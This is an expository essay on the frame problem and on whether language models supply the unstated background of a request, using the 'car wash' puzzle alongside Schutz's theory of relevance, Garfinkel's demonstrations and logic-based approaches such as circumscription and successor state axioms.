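# The frame problem and whether language models can recover the unstated background of a request

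## What a request leaves unsaid

The background of a request is everything the request relies on but does not state, including facts about the world, the asker's purpose, and habits that both sides take for granted. People supply this background for one another without noticing, and whether a machine can do the same is an old question in artificial intelligence. A short example from February 2026 has become standard. A user of the social network Mastodon typed into four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and then, "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to that user's post and names the chatbots as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking.

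The question is useful because it is so easy that nobody needs expertise to answer it. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a case where a conspicuous cue (the short distance) favors one answer but an unstated condition rules that answer out. The paper gives similar everyday cases, such as a pharmacy around the corner that cannot fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document. A hidden constraint is an unstated fact that determines which answer to a request is right.

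The hidden constraint here is that the car must be at the car wash to be washed, and it is not there yet. The asker also assumes much more. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post about the puzzle, lists a minimum: the asker is with the car, the car runs, and the aim is to get it washed at the car wash nearby. The list could be longer. The asker cares more about getting the car clean than about taking a walk. "Drive" means drive the dirty car, not a second one in the garage. "Walk" means go on foot and leave the car behind, not push it. The car wash is open and will not send somebody to fetch the car.

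Almost nothing else about the situation affects the answer. The car has a color and a license plate, and perhaps a child seat in the back. The street has a name. Walking 50 meters takes less than a minute, saves a little fuel and is good for the walker. Even the distance, the one measurement the asker gave, is irrelevant, since the car would have to make the trip whether it was five meters or five kilometers. But an irrelevant fact can become relevant when circumstances change, as tire pressure does when a tire is flat.

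Some people online blamed the puzzle itself, and IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes the complaint that the example was "stupid and unclear". The wording doesn't strictly entail that the car is at home, since the asker might have left it at the car wash that morning. But driving would hardly be an option then, and the asker offers it as one, which suggests that the car is within reach. *The Car Wash Test* appeals here to the maxims of Paul Grice, the philosopher who described conversation as cooperative, under which a listener who hears of no unusual circumstances may assume the usual ones. That seems right, and it is enough for the listener to answer "drive" without asking a clarifying question.

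Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that when the survey company Rapidata showed the question to 10,000 people with two buttons to choose from, only 71.5% correctly chose driving. Wunderlich, who writes for a company that sells access to models, had expected far more. Some of the others may have clicked carelessly, but the result still suggests that people do not always supply the unstated background.

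### Having a fact, using it, and leaving the rest out

Answering the request well takes three abilities that are easily confused. First, a system must have the relevant background fact, in this case that a car has to be where the washing happens in order to get clean. Second, it must use that fact without being prompted, when the user asks only about walking and driving. Third, it must ignore irrelevant facts, which here include fuel economy and fresh air, and it must also ignore the fact about the car when that does not apply.

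A system can have a relevant fact and still not use it. In a small experiment, Jo asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with the distance changed to 100 meters, and got no correct answer in 20 runs. Jo then gave the model the role of an expert adviser and described the user as a woman at home with a 2022 Honda Civic in her driveway. The model recommended driving, the correct answer, in only 6 of 20 runs. After each failure, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself every time.

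Jo concedes that this follow-up is a leading question, and the study is a pilot, with twenty runs per condition on one model and one puzzle. Still, the follow-up added no information about the car and only pointed to what was already there. In another condition, Jo left out the description of the user and had the model write down its situation and task before answering. The model then recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs, which should not have happened if it had been missing a fact.

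In one of the answers Wunderlich collected, the same model wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking. A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the remark at least shows that the fact was available to it.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in a larger collection of requests. Each request involved something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included unneeded numbers that could prompt a calculation. They took the answers in which four models had noticed the impossibility but gone along with the request anyway, then asked about the underlying fact by itself. Each model gave a sound answer more than nine times in ten. This rate probably overstates how often the models know the relevant fact, because the cases came from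 answers that already showed some awareness of the problem. Where an answer showed none, the model may not have known the fact at all.

A failure to leave out irrelevant considerations is harder to detect, because the system can still give the right answer. In Wunderlich's first round of tests, two of Perplexity's models, Sonar and Sonar Pro, recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so walking pollutes more. Their reasoning did not include the fact that the car had to be at the car wash. A correct answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that a system has used the unstated background.

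A program that always recommends driving would also pass. Li and colleagues expose such a program by sending the asker to the car wash to buy a gift card. Walking is now the sensible choice, but the program still recommends driving. This error, acting on a hidden constraint that does not apply, is called over-activation. To detect it, Li and colleagues measure selectivity, which is how far a model's choice changes when they remove the constraint from an otherwise identical request. Removing the constraint can take only a small change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. All ten models in their main comparison over-activated more often than the people who rated the same items, who did so about one time in ten.

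A program can also fail by checking too much. It might consider the car's location, but only while reviewing everything else it has stored, including the tires, the weather, the street name, and the history of the car wash. It can't tell that the location, out of several million facts, is the one that settles the matter, so it either never finishes or finishes too late to be useful.

All of these cases rely on what a system outputs, but Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked inside two models in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to tell requests in which a hidden constraint applied from requests in which it did not. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B tended to ignore such constraints in its answers.

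They then copied internal numbers from a run on a version of the request that stated the constraint into a run on the version that did not. This moved Qwen3-14B's answer a long way toward the right choice but hardly changed GPT-OSS-20B's, as if the information were present in that model but unconnected to its decision. A probe's accuracy alone would not establish much, because the probe may be detecting wording that merely accompanies a constraint. Together with the copying experiment, it makes a decent case that at least one model can have the fact without using it, and that this gap exists in its internal processing as well as its behavior.

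### The frame problem and the relevance problem

Commenters on the forum Hacker News connected the car wash question with the frame problem, and Jo calls it a clean modern example of that problem. The name covers two problems. The logical frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969, is how to describe in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Driving to the car wash changes the car's location but not its color or owner. A program that reasons by strict deduction can conclude that the color and owner stay the same only if someone adds statements saying so (frame axioms), and many such statements are needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical problem as more or less solved. The wider relevance problem is how a mind or machine brings to bear what matters in a situation without first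 examining everything that does not. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. Which result matters depends on the robot's task. If it is making tea, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant result is the bare patch of shelf.

Quick access to stored facts does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a web search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. But someone must first think to look for them.

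The car wash request contains a little of both problems. To see why walking fails, one has to conclude that the car stays put while its owner walks away. A logic of action that solves the frame problem can derive this, because walking leaves the car's location unchanged. But such a logic does not provide a way to recognize that the car matters when the question is how a person should cover 50 meters. This more interesting part of the example belongs to the relevance problem.

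### Rule-based systems and language models

Researchers have tried to give machines the background in two different ways. One is a rule-based system, a program that reasons from facts and rules people have written. To prepare one for the car wash, a programmer might enter that a thing must be where the washing happens, that a car moves when somebody drives it, and that it does not move when its owner goes for a walk. The program combines these statements mechanically and concludes that the owner should drive. Anyone can inspect the statements and correct a wrong one. But the program has only what somebody thought to enter, and the early successes of this approach came in confined settings such as chess, where the designers could decide in advance what might matter.

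A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. To produce an answer, it predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text, without anyone having entered rules about subjects such as cars.

Any background knowledge the model has comes from its training. Most of that is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. The model makes a guess, and the training program compares it with what the writer wrote, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more likely. This process repeats an enormous number of times. Text about washing cars is easier to predict for a model whose numbers reflect how people wash cars, so the model picks up facts by learning to predict text. It presumably picks up the habit of recommending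 a walk whenever a distance is short in the same way, and both Jo and Wunderlich blame that habit for the wrong answers.

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says that a model can go wrong on a kind of question it has not seen before. His colleague Marina Danilevsky says that the car wash puzzle no longer works as a challenge because it has been on Reddit and models have learned it. Her claim may be too broad, but a correct answer to the famous wording is now weaker evidence of a model's ability than it was in February 2026.

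Chatbots also go through feedback training, which is further training on people's judgments of a model's answers. Commonly, the model produces two answers to the same request, a person marks the better one, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like it more likely. Because human judgments are slow to collect, developers often train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions in place of fresh judgments.

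Such training can convey background that nobody has put into words. A person who rates "drive" above "walk" need not mention the car, or even be able to explain the choice. However, the training data includes only the preference, not the person's reason for it.

Each of these methods rests on an assumption about what the background is. Building a rule-based system makes sense if the background consists of facts and rules that people could write down, however many there are. Training a language model makes sense if enough of the background leaves traces in what people write and which answers they prefer, whether or not anyone could state it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, held that much of it is know-how, a skill in dealing with things and people that no set of facts and rules can restate. On this view, a person sees that the car has to come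 along because that person lives among cars and errands and wants things done. It remains an open question how much of this a machine could learn from text and feedback without taking part in human life.

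## Schutz on relevance and Garfinkel's demonstrations, 1940s to 1967

Alfred Schutz (1899–1959) asked how people come to share a background. He grew up and studied law and social science in Vienna, and worked for a bank while writing philosophy in his spare time. After the Nazis annexed Austria, he emigrated to New York, where he kept working for the same firm and also taught at the New School for Social Research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz* traces his project to his reading of Max Weber, the sociologist who wanted social science to explain actions by what they mean to the people who perform them. Schutz agreed but thought Weber had left too much about meaning unexamined, so he turned to phenomenology, Edmund Husserl's method of describing experience as it appears to the person who has it.

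Schutz's essay "Common-Sense and Scientific Interpretation of Human Action" (1953) contains his best-known sentence: "Strictly speaking, there are no such things as facts, pure and simple." He meant that by the time anyone considers a fact, the mind has already picked it out of a wider context and interpreted it. *Alfred Schutz’s Theory of Relevance* (2022) stresses that he did not deny that a world exists independently of anyone's thinking. People grasp real aspects of that world, but only those relevant to them. In the car wash request, the car is still in the driveway whatever the listener thinks, but the listener picks out that fact and passes over the car's color, which is just as true.

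If Schutz is right, the program that checks everything is a poor model of a person, because a person's mind makes a selection before anything appears as a fact. This moves the relevance problem to an earlier point without solving it, since something must still make the selection, and usually make it well.

Schutz's main attempt to say what does so is *Reflections on the Problem of Relevance*. He worked on it in 1947 and 1951 but never published it. Richard Zaner published it in 1970, and it is now in Schutz's *Collected Papers V. Phenomenology and the Social Sciences* (2011). Thomas Luckmann, a student of Schutz's, introduced the German edition, *Das Problem der Relevanz* (1971). He describes the work as Schutz's first systematic treatment of the subject and, apart from a sketch based on it, his only one. Luckmann explains that Schutz needed such a theory because his studies of attention,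 imagination and practical action all eventually led back to people's interests, and he still had to say what an interest was.

### The rope and the snake

Schutz borrowed his main example from Carneades, a Greek sceptic of the second century BC. A man enters a dimly lit room, sees something coiled in a corner, and cannot tell whether it is rope or a snake. In the ancient version, which Sextus Empiricus preserves, the man notices that the thing is not moving, which suggests rope. Then he remembers that snakes also lie still in cold weather, so he prods it with a stick. Carneades was interested in how plausible a belief has to be before a person acts on it. Schutz used the example to distinguish three ways something can be relevant.

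Topical relevance makes something the theme of a person's attention. The man does not attend to the room's walls and floor because they are as he expects. The coil becomes his theme because he cannot tell what it is. Gyollai and De Biasio (2026) explain in *Bartlett meets Schutz and Husserl* that this can happen when nothing a person knows fits the object, or when two familiar kinds of thing fit it about equally well.

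Interpretational relevance concerns the knowledge the man uses to work out what the thing is. Its shape, color and stillness bear on the answer, and so do the season and the country. Gyollai and De Biasio remark that a man in a Glasgow hotel room would be unlikely to think of a snake.

Motivational relevance is the purpose or concern that makes the answer matter to the man. If the thing is a snake, it might bite him, so he has a reason to leave the room. A zoologist might want to move closer without disturbing it.

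Schutz divides motives into two kinds. An "in-order-to" motive is the result a person pictures as already achieved. The man picks up the stick, for example, in order to find out what the thing is. A "because" motive lies in the past, such as a fright that left him afraid of snakes, and he can usually identify it only by looking back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that observers who ignore this difference often mistake the outcome of an action for its purpose. If a man comes home from the car wash with a dirty car, he may still have gone there to get it washed and found the place closed.

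The three kinds of relevance continually affect one another. A man's motives influence what becomes the theme and which knowledge comes to mind. A man with no fear of snakes and no interest in them might never notice the coil, and a man who came in looking for rope would probably see rope. Interpretation also affects motives and themes. Once the man decides that he is looking at a snake, he has a new motive, to get away, and new themes, such as whether the snake is alive and whether it is venomous.

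Schutz also distinguishes imposed relevance, where a theme forces itself on a person, from intrinsic relevance, where the person chooses the theme. The coil imposes itself on the man, who chooses to look into whether the snake is venomous. Much ordinary attention is chosen. In an example from Gyollai and De Biasio, someone waiting for a friend in a bakery searches the trays for a Danish pastry, then turns to the faces in the room when the friend is due, and the pastries fade into the background. A request from another person begins as an imposed theme, because the listener did not choose it.

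Inquiry also has to stop somewhere. The cover of Schütz's German edition carries the question of when a problem seems solved well enough for our purposes that we break off the investigation. His scheme suggests that the purpose determines how much certainty is enough. A man fetching his coat can leave the coil unidentified, but a man who intends to sleep in the room cannot. A program that never finishes checking lacks this kind of limit. This is only an outline of an answer, since a man could be satisfied that he had checked enough and be wrong.

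### The stock of knowledge

To interpret the coil, the man must already know something about ropes and snakes. Schutz used the term "stock of knowledge" for everything a person has learned and takes for granted until something goes wrong. Some of it comes from the person's own experience, but much comes from other people, through upbringing and language. It builds up by what Husserl called sedimentation, after the way sand and mud settle into rock. A child's first trip through a car wash may seem remarkable, but years later the adult knows that people bring cars there and may not remember learning it.

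What a person retains from an experience depends on what mattered to them at the time. A child who loved the brushes and a parent who worried about the paint would learn different things from the same car wash. Past interests therefore shape the stock of knowledge, which in turn affects what the person later finds familiar, strange or interesting.

Much of the stock of knowledge consists of types. Typification is grasping a thing or person as one of a familiar kind, and Schutz holds that it happens in perception itself rather than in a separate act of classifying afterward. A person who spots a bakery from down the street sees pastries in the window before they can tell which kind. The type also brings expectations about what the person has not yet seen or tasted, and these can turn out wrong. *Bartlett meets Schutz and Husserl* gives the example of one of its authors, who bit into a croissant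 in the Netherlands expecting pistachio cream and got cheese.

The same thing can fall under many types, and a person's interest or purpose decides which one counts, since none is correct on its own. Schutz's example in the 1953 essay is Rover, an Irish setter who is also a dog, a mammal and an animal. His owner knows him as a companion and has no particular reason to think of him as a typical Irish setter.

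People rely on their types only "until further notice," as Schutz puts it. A type is looser than a strict rule because it allows exceptions and a person can revise it after a surprise. Schutz also compared relevance to the contour lines on a map, but he added that a person always draws the lines from his or her present situation. No single map could therefore serve every occasion. Such a map would have to mark everything, since anything might someday matter to somebody.

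Schutz supported these claims with descriptions of experience rather than experiments. Some of the closest experimental evidence comes from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering*, published in 1932, the same year as Schutz's first book. Bartlett showed people simple shapes for a fraction of a second and asked them to draw what they had seen. Gyollai and De Biasio report that people often drew a square with a missing side as a complete square, and named an odd pendulum-like shape after something familiar, such as an anchor or a pickaxe. This fits the idea that people grasp new things as instances of known types. But because the participants drew from memory, we cannot tell whether the types affected what they saw or only what they remembered.

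Bartlett's evidence about motives is weaker. He had people read a Native American story and retell it at growing intervals. In the story, a man refuses to join a war party, saying his relatives would not know what had become of him. During the First World War, only two participants forgot this detail, but it disappeared from retellings after the war. Bartlett thought people had remembered it because it resembled their own situation. He may be right, but the later retellings also came after a longer delay, which could explain the loss without any change of interest.

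### How one person understands another's request

The man with the coil deals only with his own stock of knowledge. A request involves two people, who have led different lives and cannot see into each other's minds. In the 1953 essay, Schutz argues that they manage to understand each other because each makes two assumptions without noticing.

Schutz describes two assumptions that people make about each other, which he calls idealizations because they are never exactly true. The first is that standpoints are interchangeable. I assume that if I stood where you stand, I would see things much as you do and have the same things within my reach. The second is that our purposes and interests are similar enough. I assume that the differences between our lives do not matter for what we are doing now, and that we have both selected and interpreted the things around us in the same way, or closely enough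 for practical purposes. I also assume that you assume the same of me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of words, which carry different associations for each speaker because each has met them on different occasions. People set these differences aside, usually without trouble.

Schutz then explains how a question connects the motives of two people. One person asks in order to get an answer, and the other answers because they were asked, so the asker's purpose becomes the answerer's reason. The answerer has to grasp what the asker is trying to do, but only as a typical purpose, such as going to school, making a purchase or getting married. The answerer doesn't need access to the asker's private thoughts.

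How well two people understand each other depends on how they meet. Face to face, they can correct their ideas of each other immediately. Someone who knows the other person only through letters or reports has to infer more, and the risk of misunderstanding grows with the other person's anonymity. A typed question from a stranger, such as the one about the car wash, is close to the most anonymous case.

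Suppose a person is asked that question. It imposes a theme on the listener, which is how to get to a place 50 meters away. Taken alone, this theme brings to mind a typical short errand, which people do on foot. But the asker has also mentioned wanting to wash a car. The listener takes this to mean getting the car clean at a car wash, where people typically bring their cars. The car is now part of the theme, so the answer depends on where the car is rather than on the distance.

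The assumption of interchangeable standpoints explains why the asker can leave out the car's location. The asker takes for granted that anybody in the same position would know the car was at home, and expects the listener to fill this in. The assumption of similar purposes explains why the listener does not wonder whether the asker mainly wants exercise. The gift-card version of the request supports Schutz's decision to base the whole scheme on motivational relevance, because changing only the purpose changes the right answer.

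On this account, a person who answers "walk" has matched the theme to a type and stopped before taking the purpose into account. This describes the mistake well but does not predict who will make it. Nearly three in ten people in the Rapidata survey chose walking. Schutz could say that their own purpose was to get through the survey, and that either button would do. This may well be true of some of them, but one could explain almost any wrong answer by supposing a purpose that nobody has observed.

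### Garfinkel's demonstrations

The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel looked for ways to make this shared background visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he drew on Schutz in founding ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of one another in everyday life. His *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) describes several exercises he set his students.

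In one of Garfinkel's demonstrations, students wrote an ordinary conversation on the left side of a page and what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about on the right. One student handed in an exchange between a husband and wife. The husband mentions that their son Dana managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. His wife asks whether he took Dana to the record store, and he replies that they went to the shoe repair shop. On the right side, the student explained that Dana was four, that his father was bringing him home from nursery school, and that Dana had always been too short to reach the meter before. The student also explained that the wife took the penny in the meter to mean that her husband had parked somewhere with Dana, and she wanted to know where.

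Students found the left side easy and the right side much harder. Many asked how much Garfinkel wanted them to write. He kept asking for more accuracy and clarity, and finally told them to assume that he would know what the speakers had talked about only from reading their words literally. They then gave up and said the task was impossible. According to Garfinkel, they were complaining about more than the amount of writing. Each explanation brought in further matters that needed explaining, so the task grew as they worked.

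Garfinkel concluded that speakers understand each other because they share ways of recognizing how somebody is talking, which let them work out what the person means as the conversation goes along. He did not think a more patient student could have listed this shared understanding as a set of items. His evidence supports a narrower conclusion, since the right side of the page contains much of the background, including the boy's age and the reason for the wife's question. The students failed when they had to write an account that relied on no background in its reader, which nobody could do because a reader has to understand the words already. Garfinkel also decided for himself what counted as clear enough, so he could have rejected any answer.

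The exercise therefore shows that no statement of the background is complete, but leaves open whether some part of it cannot be stated. Dreyfus later argued that some of it cannot, because much of the background is skill. For most purposes an incomplete statement is good enough because the reader can fill in the rest, which is why the husband and wife needed only a few words. But a programmer writing facts and rules for a machine faces nearly the same task that the students could not complete, because the machine starts with no background for filling in what is missing.

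In another exercise, students drew friends or acquaintances into ordinary conversation and insisted that they clarify commonplace remarks, acting as if this were normal. Twenty-three students reported 25 such encounters. A woman in one student's car pool said she had had a flat tire, and the student asked what she meant. She looked stunned, then replied angrily that "a flat tire is a flat tire." Another student's husband remarked that he was tired, and she asked whether he meant physically, mentally or just bored. He guessed it was mostly physical, and when she kept questioning his remarks, he told her to drop dead.

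The woman with the flat tire could presumably have explained that the tire had lost its air, and the husband did answer at first. They seem to have been angry because they thought the other person ought to have understood, which suggests that people also demand the assumption of shared standpoints from one another. However, the reports are weak evidence by experimental standards. The students who wrote them knew what Garfinkel was looking for, and he had no comparison group. People may also get angry at such questions simply because they sound like mockery.

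Garfinkel found the same reliance on background when people followed written instructions. Two graduate students were using a set of rules to code more than 1,500 patient files from a psychiatric clinic into standard categories. To decide whether a rule fitted a file, they relied on what they already knew about how the clinic worked, although the coding was supposed to produce that knowledge. They treated the rules as if they included unwritten additions such as "et cetera" and "unless."

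Garfinkel thought that agreements between people work in a similar way. Each has an unstated "et cetera" clause that lets the parties treat an unforeseen case as one the agreement covered all along. Adding another rule does not remove the clause, since the new rule also needs one. "Drive, because the car has to be there" is sound advice unless the car wash is closed, the car has no fuel, a neighbor has already taken it there, and so on.

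Garfinkel also tested how people make sense of answers. Ten undergraduates, who believed they were trying out a new kind of counseling, asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems over an intercom. The supposed counselor gave answers in an order Garfinkel had fixed in advance with a table of random numbers. The students still took the answers as advice. When two answers conflicted, they explained the conflict, for instance by supposing that the counselor had learned more about the problem in the meantime. The students were supplying the background themselves, because the counselor had used none in answering. A person's feeling of being understood is therefore poor evidence that they have been.

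### Objections to Schutz

Schutz left his theory of relevance unfinished. Cox (1978), in *Schutz's Reflections on Relevance*, calls the text fragmentary and interprets it for that reason. Schutz himself ended his discussion of how the three kinds of relevance depend on one another with a section on the shortcomings of his presentation. *The Structures of the Life-World*, which Luckmann completed after Schutz's death, restates the theory more thoroughly. This resolves the problem with the manuscript, but the theory itself has two further difficulties.

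One difficulty is that the scheme looks circular. The man notices the coil because he is afraid of snakes, but his fear can play a part only if he has already taken the coil for a possible snake. Schutz could reply that the man enters the room with a purpose and a stock of knowledge from earlier situations, which came in turn from situations before them. This is a reasonable reply for an adult, whose history accounts for the starting point, but it is of little help to anyone who wants to build such a system, because it does not explain how the selection happens. Gyollai and De Biasio likewise describe the experience but not the underlying process.

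Schutz saw how much a person would need to know without such selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he listed what a fully rational action would require the person to know: how the goal affected every other goal, what by-products would follow, which means were available, how these would interfere with one another, and how everybody else involved understood all of this. Schutz thought that such actions might never occur in everyday life. His list fairly describes the program that checks everything, and it is good reason to think that people do something else, though he could not say how they do it.

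The phrase "until further notice" raises the other difficulty. If people followed their types until something went wrong, they would stumble over every unusual remark. Somebody who heard "lovely weather" in a downpour would take it literally, then have to start again when it made no sense. Usually the listener gets the joke at once. People also leave familiar patterns out of boredom or curiosity, when no problem has forced them to. Schutz could answer that applying a type always takes some adjustment, because it never fits a new situation exactly, and in places he does write about spontaneity. But he says little about what guides the adjustment when nothing has gone wrong yet. The car wash request requires this kind of adjustment, because a good listener foresees that walking will leave the asker at the car wash without a car.

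The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz* questions Schutz's emphasis on interpretation. He describes the everyday world as already interpreted by common sense and ordinary language, but he does not ask what they are interpreting. According to the encyclopedia, things have uses and values before anyone applies a concept to them. In Schutz's defense, he places typification inside perception, below deliberate judgment, and he makes a thing's meaning depend on the purposes of the person dealing with it. This defense depends on whether a type is only knowledge about a thing or also a readiness to handle it appropriately.

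## The frame problem in logic, 1969 to 2001

The question of whether familiarity with the world comes down to knowing facts became practical once people tried to program common sense. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) assumed that it does. They conceded that "we may only think we use facts," but they considered a machine that manipulates facts the most promising way to both build and understand intelligence.

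McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a course of action will achieve its goal. Such a program needs a description of the world from which the right action follows, and a mechanism for finding the proof. Their paper deals only with the description, which they wrote in a notation called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so the program has only some facts about it. A fluent is anything that can differ from one situation to another, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. An action leads from one situation to the next.

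McCarthy and Hayes tried the notation on a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it. They assumed that the person has a phone book and a telephone, that the book lists the number, and that the other party is at home, which seemed to be enough. But they could not prove that the two would end up in conversation, because nothing in the premises guaranteed that the caller still had the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other party was still at home. They added both points explicitly and called the additions "quite ad hoc."

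### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with two actions, painting an object and moving it. Two effect axioms describe what the actions do:

- After Paint(x, c), the color of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Object A is red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would expect a blue object in the garden, but only its position follows from the axioms. The object was blue just after the painting, and the axioms leave open whether moving it changed its color again. Two frame axioms close the gap:

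- If x has color c before Move(x, p), it has color c afterward.
- If x is at position p before Paint(x, c), it is at position p afterward.

Now both conclusions follow. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so the designer needs a great many frame axioms. With 100 actions and 200 properties, there are 20,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes two properties, the designer writes 200 effect axioms and 19,800 frame axioms. In teaching slides on knowledge representation, Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that the designer would have to state, for example, that opening a door or using the phone does not change an object's color.

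An ordinary computer program that stores the world as a table avoids this problem, because it overwrites the entry for an object's position and leaves the other entries as they are. McCarthy and Hayes proposed to imitate this by attaching a set of fluents to a "frame", describing each action only by what it changes, and presuming that everything else stays the same. They did not develop the idea. It is harder to carry out in logic than in a table, because a fact about the new situation holds only if the program can derive it.

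### Assuming that nothing else has changed

People assume that an action leaves a thing as it was unless they have reason to think otherwise. Researchers call this rule the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because such logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose a program has concluded that an object kept its color when somebody moved it. If the program then learns that the object went into a pot of paint, it must withdraw that conclusion, which classical logic does not allow. The designer could add the pot of paint to the rule as an exception, but the exceptions are endless, and the program would have to prove that none of them applied before it could use the rule.

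A non-monotonic logic allows a program to draw a conclusion when it has no contrary evidence and to withdraw the conclusion if such evidence arrives. Philosophers had studied this kind of reasoning since at least the 1950s. According to *Defeasible Reasoning*, artificial intelligence researchers rediscovered it around 1980 while trying to solve the frame problem, unaware of the philosophers' work.

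Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules of inference that depend on what is consistent. His "frame default" lets a program conclude that a thing still has a property after an action if it had the property before and nothing the program can derive contradicts this. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), gives the example of Alice, who is in a room when Bob enters. The program concludes that Alice is still there because nothing contradicts it.

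McCarthy's version, circumscription, keeps exceptions to a minimum. The designer introduces a predicate for abnormality, which applies when something about an event makes a fact stop holding. Under a single axiom, any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event still holds after it. Circumscription adds the assumption that there are no more abnormalities than the axioms require. McCarthy defined this precisely using the models of the axioms, which are the possible histories that fit them. A model is minimal if no otherwise comparable model has only some of its abnormalities and no others. The program may conclude whatever is true in every minimal model. In the painting example, a change of color during the move would be an abnormality that no axiom requires, so the program concludes that the object is still blue.

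### The Yale shooting problem

In 1986, Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this simple version fails on a very short story. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots a man. The two Yale researchers used four axioms:

1. The man is alive at the start.
2. After a loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when a shot occurs, the man is dead afterward, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
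4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event still holds after it.

No axiom connects waiting with any change, so the gun should stay loaded and the man should die. Reasoning forward in time gives this result. Nothing requires an abnormality during the loading or the wait, so we assume none. The man is then alive and the gun loaded when the shot is fired, and by axiom 3 he dies.

One can also work backward, assuming first that the shot was not abnormal with respect to the man's being alive. By axiom 3, the gun cannot have been loaded when the shot occurred. But it was loaded just before the wait, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. In this history, the gun somehow comes unloaded during the wait, and the man survives.

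| | Expected history | Unwanted history |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | man alive | man alive |
| After loading | man alive, gun loaded | man alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | man alive, gun loaded | man alive, gun not loaded |
| After the shot | man dead | man alive |
| Only abnormality | man's being alive, at the shot | gun's being loaded, during the wait |

Both histories are possible, and each contains one abnormality. If the gun stays loaded through the wait, the abnormality comes from axiom 3 at the shot; otherwise it comes from axiom 4 during the wait. Neither history's abnormalities are a subset of the other's, so both models are minimal. The program may conclude only what is true in both models, so it cannot determine whether the man is alive or dead after the shot.

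One remedy, proposed by Yoav Shoham, is to prefer histories in which abnormalities come as late as possible, which picks out the expected history. But Hanks and McDermott pointed out that this defeats the purpose of circumscription, which was supposed to be a general addition to logic that would yield sensible conclusions for any subject. With this remedy, a person first has to work out which conclusions are sensible for a given kind of problem, then find a preference that delivers them. The preference can also pick out the wrong history. If several years pass before the shot, it is reasonable to expect that the gun is no longer loaded.

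Lifschitz argues that the example did less damage than people thought at the time. Hanks and McDermott had also restated it in default logic, but they used a default about abnormality instead of Reiter's frame default. The difference matters because the unwanted history depends on reasoning backward from the man's survival to an unloaded gun. A designer can block that step by writing the effect of shooting as a one-way rule, which leads from a loaded gun to a death but not the reverse. The frame default then keeps the gun loaded through the wait, and only the expected history remains.

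### One axiom per property

Other researchers gave up defaults and went back to classical logic. Andrew Haas, Lenhart Schubert and Reiter stopped listing what each action leaves alone and listed, for each property, the actions that could change it. If somebody is in the room who was not there before, for instance, that person must have entered. In 1991, Reiter put the idea into a standard form, the successor state axiom. For a property F, an action a and a situation s, it reads:

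F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation after the action, γ⁺ stands for the conditions under which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ for those under which it makes F false. In words, a property holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false.

For color, the axiom is that x has color c after an action if and only if the action was painting x color c, or x already had color c and the action was not painting x some other color. Object A is blue after the painting because somebody painted it blue. It is blue after the move because it was blue before, and moving is not painting. This requires no frame axiom, but the program must represent moving and painting as different actions.

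With 200 properties, the designer replaces the 200 effect axioms and 19,800 frame axioms with 200 of these axioms. Brachman and Levesque note that these are also fairly short, because few actions affect any one property.

The words "if and only if" make this work in classical logic. They imply that the designer has listed every way the property can change. If somebody can move an object into a pot of paint, the axiom for color is false and the designer has to rewrite it. Schubert gives the example of a wall. In a simple world, a wall changes color only when somebody paints or papers it, but in a richer one somebody may also spray, tile or panel it, or it may decay. He accepts this objection but still defends the method.

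### Preconditions and indirect effects

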